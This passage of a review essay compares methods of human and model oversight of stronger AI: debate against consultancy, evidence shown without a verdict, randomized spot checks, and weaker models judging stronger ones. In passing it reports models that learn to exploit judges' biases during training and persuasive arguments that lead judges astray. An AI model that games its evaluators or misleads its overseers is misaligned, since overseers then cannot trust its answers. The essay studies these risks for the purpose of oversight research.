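Carro and colleagues' results are more favourable to opposing arguments. They recruited about 690 people online, excluded those who failed an attention check or finished too quickly, and analysed 507 judgments across five conditions. In the main comparison, 92 people read a debate and 80 questioned a consultant who defended one of two statements.

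| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 38 of 92 (41.3%) | 41 of 80 (51.3%) |
| Right after | 53 of 92 (57.6%) | 39 of 80 (48.8%) |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Average confidence before and after | 58 → 68 | 57 → 73 |

The strongest evidence comes from how people changed their minds. After a debate, they switched from a wrong answer to the right one almost five times as often as the reverse. Consultancy raised their confidence more than debate did, but after it they switched in each direction about equally often, as we would expect if they followed whichever argument they happened to hear.

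The debate group's final accuracy of 57.6% is less impressive. With 92 people, both that score and the nine-point gap between the two groups' final scores could be due to chance. The debate group also started ten points lower, which gave it more room to improve. The researchers had balanced the groups so that roughly half the people held a false general belief about the topic, such as that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Debate raised these people's accuracy from 20% to 44%, so most of them still chose the wrong statement.

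Combining judges' votes may help further. Carro and colleagues grouped people who had read the same debate into threes and weighted each vote by confidence. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. The members of these groups, who came from three of the conditions, did not discuss the debate with each other. When people did discuss it, their accuracy didn't change but their confidence rose.

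Carro and colleagues compared people with their own first guesses, while Recchia and colleagues compared them with a model that was right 75% of the time. By that tougher standard, 57.6% would be a failure. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got about 85% of Carro and colleagues' questions right without debate. But an overseer who suspects a model might be misleading her can't simply adopt its answer.

The judges also started with different information. Carro and colleagues' judges did not know which statement the model would have chosen, so neither side had an advantage. Recchia and colleagues' participants could ask for the model's own answer or saw it at the outset, and they knew it was usually right. Both studies suggest that hearing the other side helps people who are on course to accept a wrong answer. A reviewer might benefit more if she read both arguments before learning the model's answer, but neither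 study tested that.

All this evidence comes from questions with two possible answers. An open-ended report has no obvious opposing answer, and someone would have to decide which of its claims to debate.

### Evidence without a verdict

Another way to avoid giving one answer an advantage is to show judges the evidence an AI collected but not its conclusion. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tried this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from replies by Gemini models. An AI fact-checker broke each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and judged whether the sentence was accurate. It repeated this up to 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of runs that agreed.

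| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person, without AI | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people, without AI | 80.6% |
| AI fact-checker | 87.7% |
| AI, with people judging the 280 sentences it was least sure about | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

On those 280 sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people without help were right 71.3% of the time. The last two rows of the table imply that people who saw the evidence the AI had collected were right about 85% of the time.

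Jain and colleagues tested ten forms of help in separate experiments. People relied too much on the AI when the help included its label, confidence and explanation. When they saw only search results and selected quotations, they did better where the AI was right and no worse where it was wrong. This fits Si and colleagues' earlier study, in which Wikipedia passages misled people much less than ChatGPT's explanations did. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) cites a newer study in which seeing a model's answers made people rely too much on the model for the low-confidence items where human judgment mattered most.

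Removing the explanation takes away the model's prose as well as its reasoning, so people may have relied on the model less partly because they saw fewer style cues. Jain and colleagues varied which information people saw but did not vary how the AI worded it.

Because the AI decides which quotations a person sees, selected evidence can still mislead, as the citations in Chanda and colleagues' study may have done. The benefit may also fade. As Jain and colleagues' raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and the more leading forms of help made them less accurate. A team using such a tool would have to keep testing it on sentences with known answers.

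### Breaking an answer into small checks

A judge who can't assess a whole answer may be able to assess pieces of it. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out mathematically when this justifies accepting a claim. The judge repeatedly asks for a detail and checks it. She rejects the claim at the first failure and accepts it once enough checks have passed. The guarantee holds only if each check has a known chance of exposing a false claim, however cleverly the model responds.

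Spot checks often have only a small chance. If the toxicologist opens four of twenty citations at random, and one of the twenty is invented, she will miss it 80% of the time. Some problems, though, have a structure that lets a random check expose an error wherever it is. Suppose a model reports that multiplying two large tables of numbers, A and B, gives a table C. The judge tosses coins to make a list r of zeros and ones, then tests whether

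A × (B × r) = C × r.

The test takes far less work than multiplying A by B. If C is wrong anywhere, the test catches the error at least half the time, so five tests with fresh coin tosses would all miss it at most once in 32 cases. The model's tone can't affect the result, since the judge only compares numbers.

Extra checks protect against false claims, but each also gives a tired judge another chance to make a mistake. If she wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps, a completely sound answer passes all 20 checks only 67% of the time. Zhang and colleagues include these errors in their model, but had no human participants and did not estimate how often people make such errors.

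Arguments about toxicity or case law are rarely structured like a multiplication, so people have to judge whether each step is reasonable. William Saunders and colleagues (2020) tried this with judges who each saw one step of an argument. The judges could flag some bad arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. A wrong step can still mislead a judge if it is worded confidently. Small checks therefore seem most promising when each compares the answer with something fixed, such as a record, a calculation or the text of a court decision.

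### Replacing the human judge with a model

Model judges are cheap and fast, and many developers already train on their ratings. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether debate helps a weaker model judge a stronger one. The experiments used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with answers that software could check. The stronger model proposed an answer and defended it. In the debate condition, a second copy acted as a critic and could agree or disagree with the answer. Neither copy had to argue for something it considered false.

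Judges were scored on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right answers and wrong ones. The table shows how much adding a critic changed the score.

| Stronger model | Judge | Task | Change in score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
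| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) |

In the three successful pairings, the critic cut the false acceptance rate by 7 to 10 points, while judges rejected about as many right answers as before. These critics gave judges something specific to check, such as an input on which a program would fail. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers. Those judges also checked much less themselves once a critic had given its opinion, which they treated as testimony. Jones and colleagues' human participants were similarly willing to accept an adviser's word.

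Elasky and colleagues found that later rounds of rebuttal added nothing, so a single independent critique gives most of the benefit with less work. They suggest testing beforehand whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge will check the critic's claims. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but five pairings are too few to establish it as a rule.

Reading a debate had mixed effects on how accurately Carro and colleagues' model judges answered factual questions. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while the small model Gemma 3 4B's fell from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, but that drop may be due to chance. Panels of seven models did no better than panels of three. When copies of one model discussed a case, those in the minority tended to adopt the majority's view whether or not it was right.

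Style can sway model judges too. Lianmin Zheng and colleagues (2023) found that model judges favoured longer answers, answers in a particular position and their own writing. Fein and colleagues found that reward models can penalise hedging. A model in training can learn to exploit these biases. Carro and colleagues cite two 2026 experiments on this. In one, training debaters against a weaker model judge improved their accuracy in mathematics but also taught them to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In the other, training with debate reduced such exploitation compared with ordinary AI feedback.

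Software can verify answers to programming problems and puzzles, but it cannot verify much of the work that needs oversight. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5. They worked alone at first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and about which the researchers felt strongly confident.

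Even specialists found this hard, agreeing with one another on an estimated 53% of pairs before the discussion, barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion when only confident judgments were counted, and to 77% when the pairs were also limited to those with a large gap in scores. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread a proposal.

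The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of the pairs. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of agents. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance. Each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, so the test can't rank the models reliably. Still, the results offer little support for relying on a model to make this kind of judgment.

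Baig and colleagues had no independent way to establish which proposal was better, so they used the researchers' preferences as the correct answers. If a polished proposal misled the researchers, a model that made the same mistake would be scored as correct. One model wrote all the proposals, which probably kept differences in polish small. Those differences will be larger when proposals come from different people and models, and scoring a model by its agreement with human experts could then reward it for favoring the same prose style they do.
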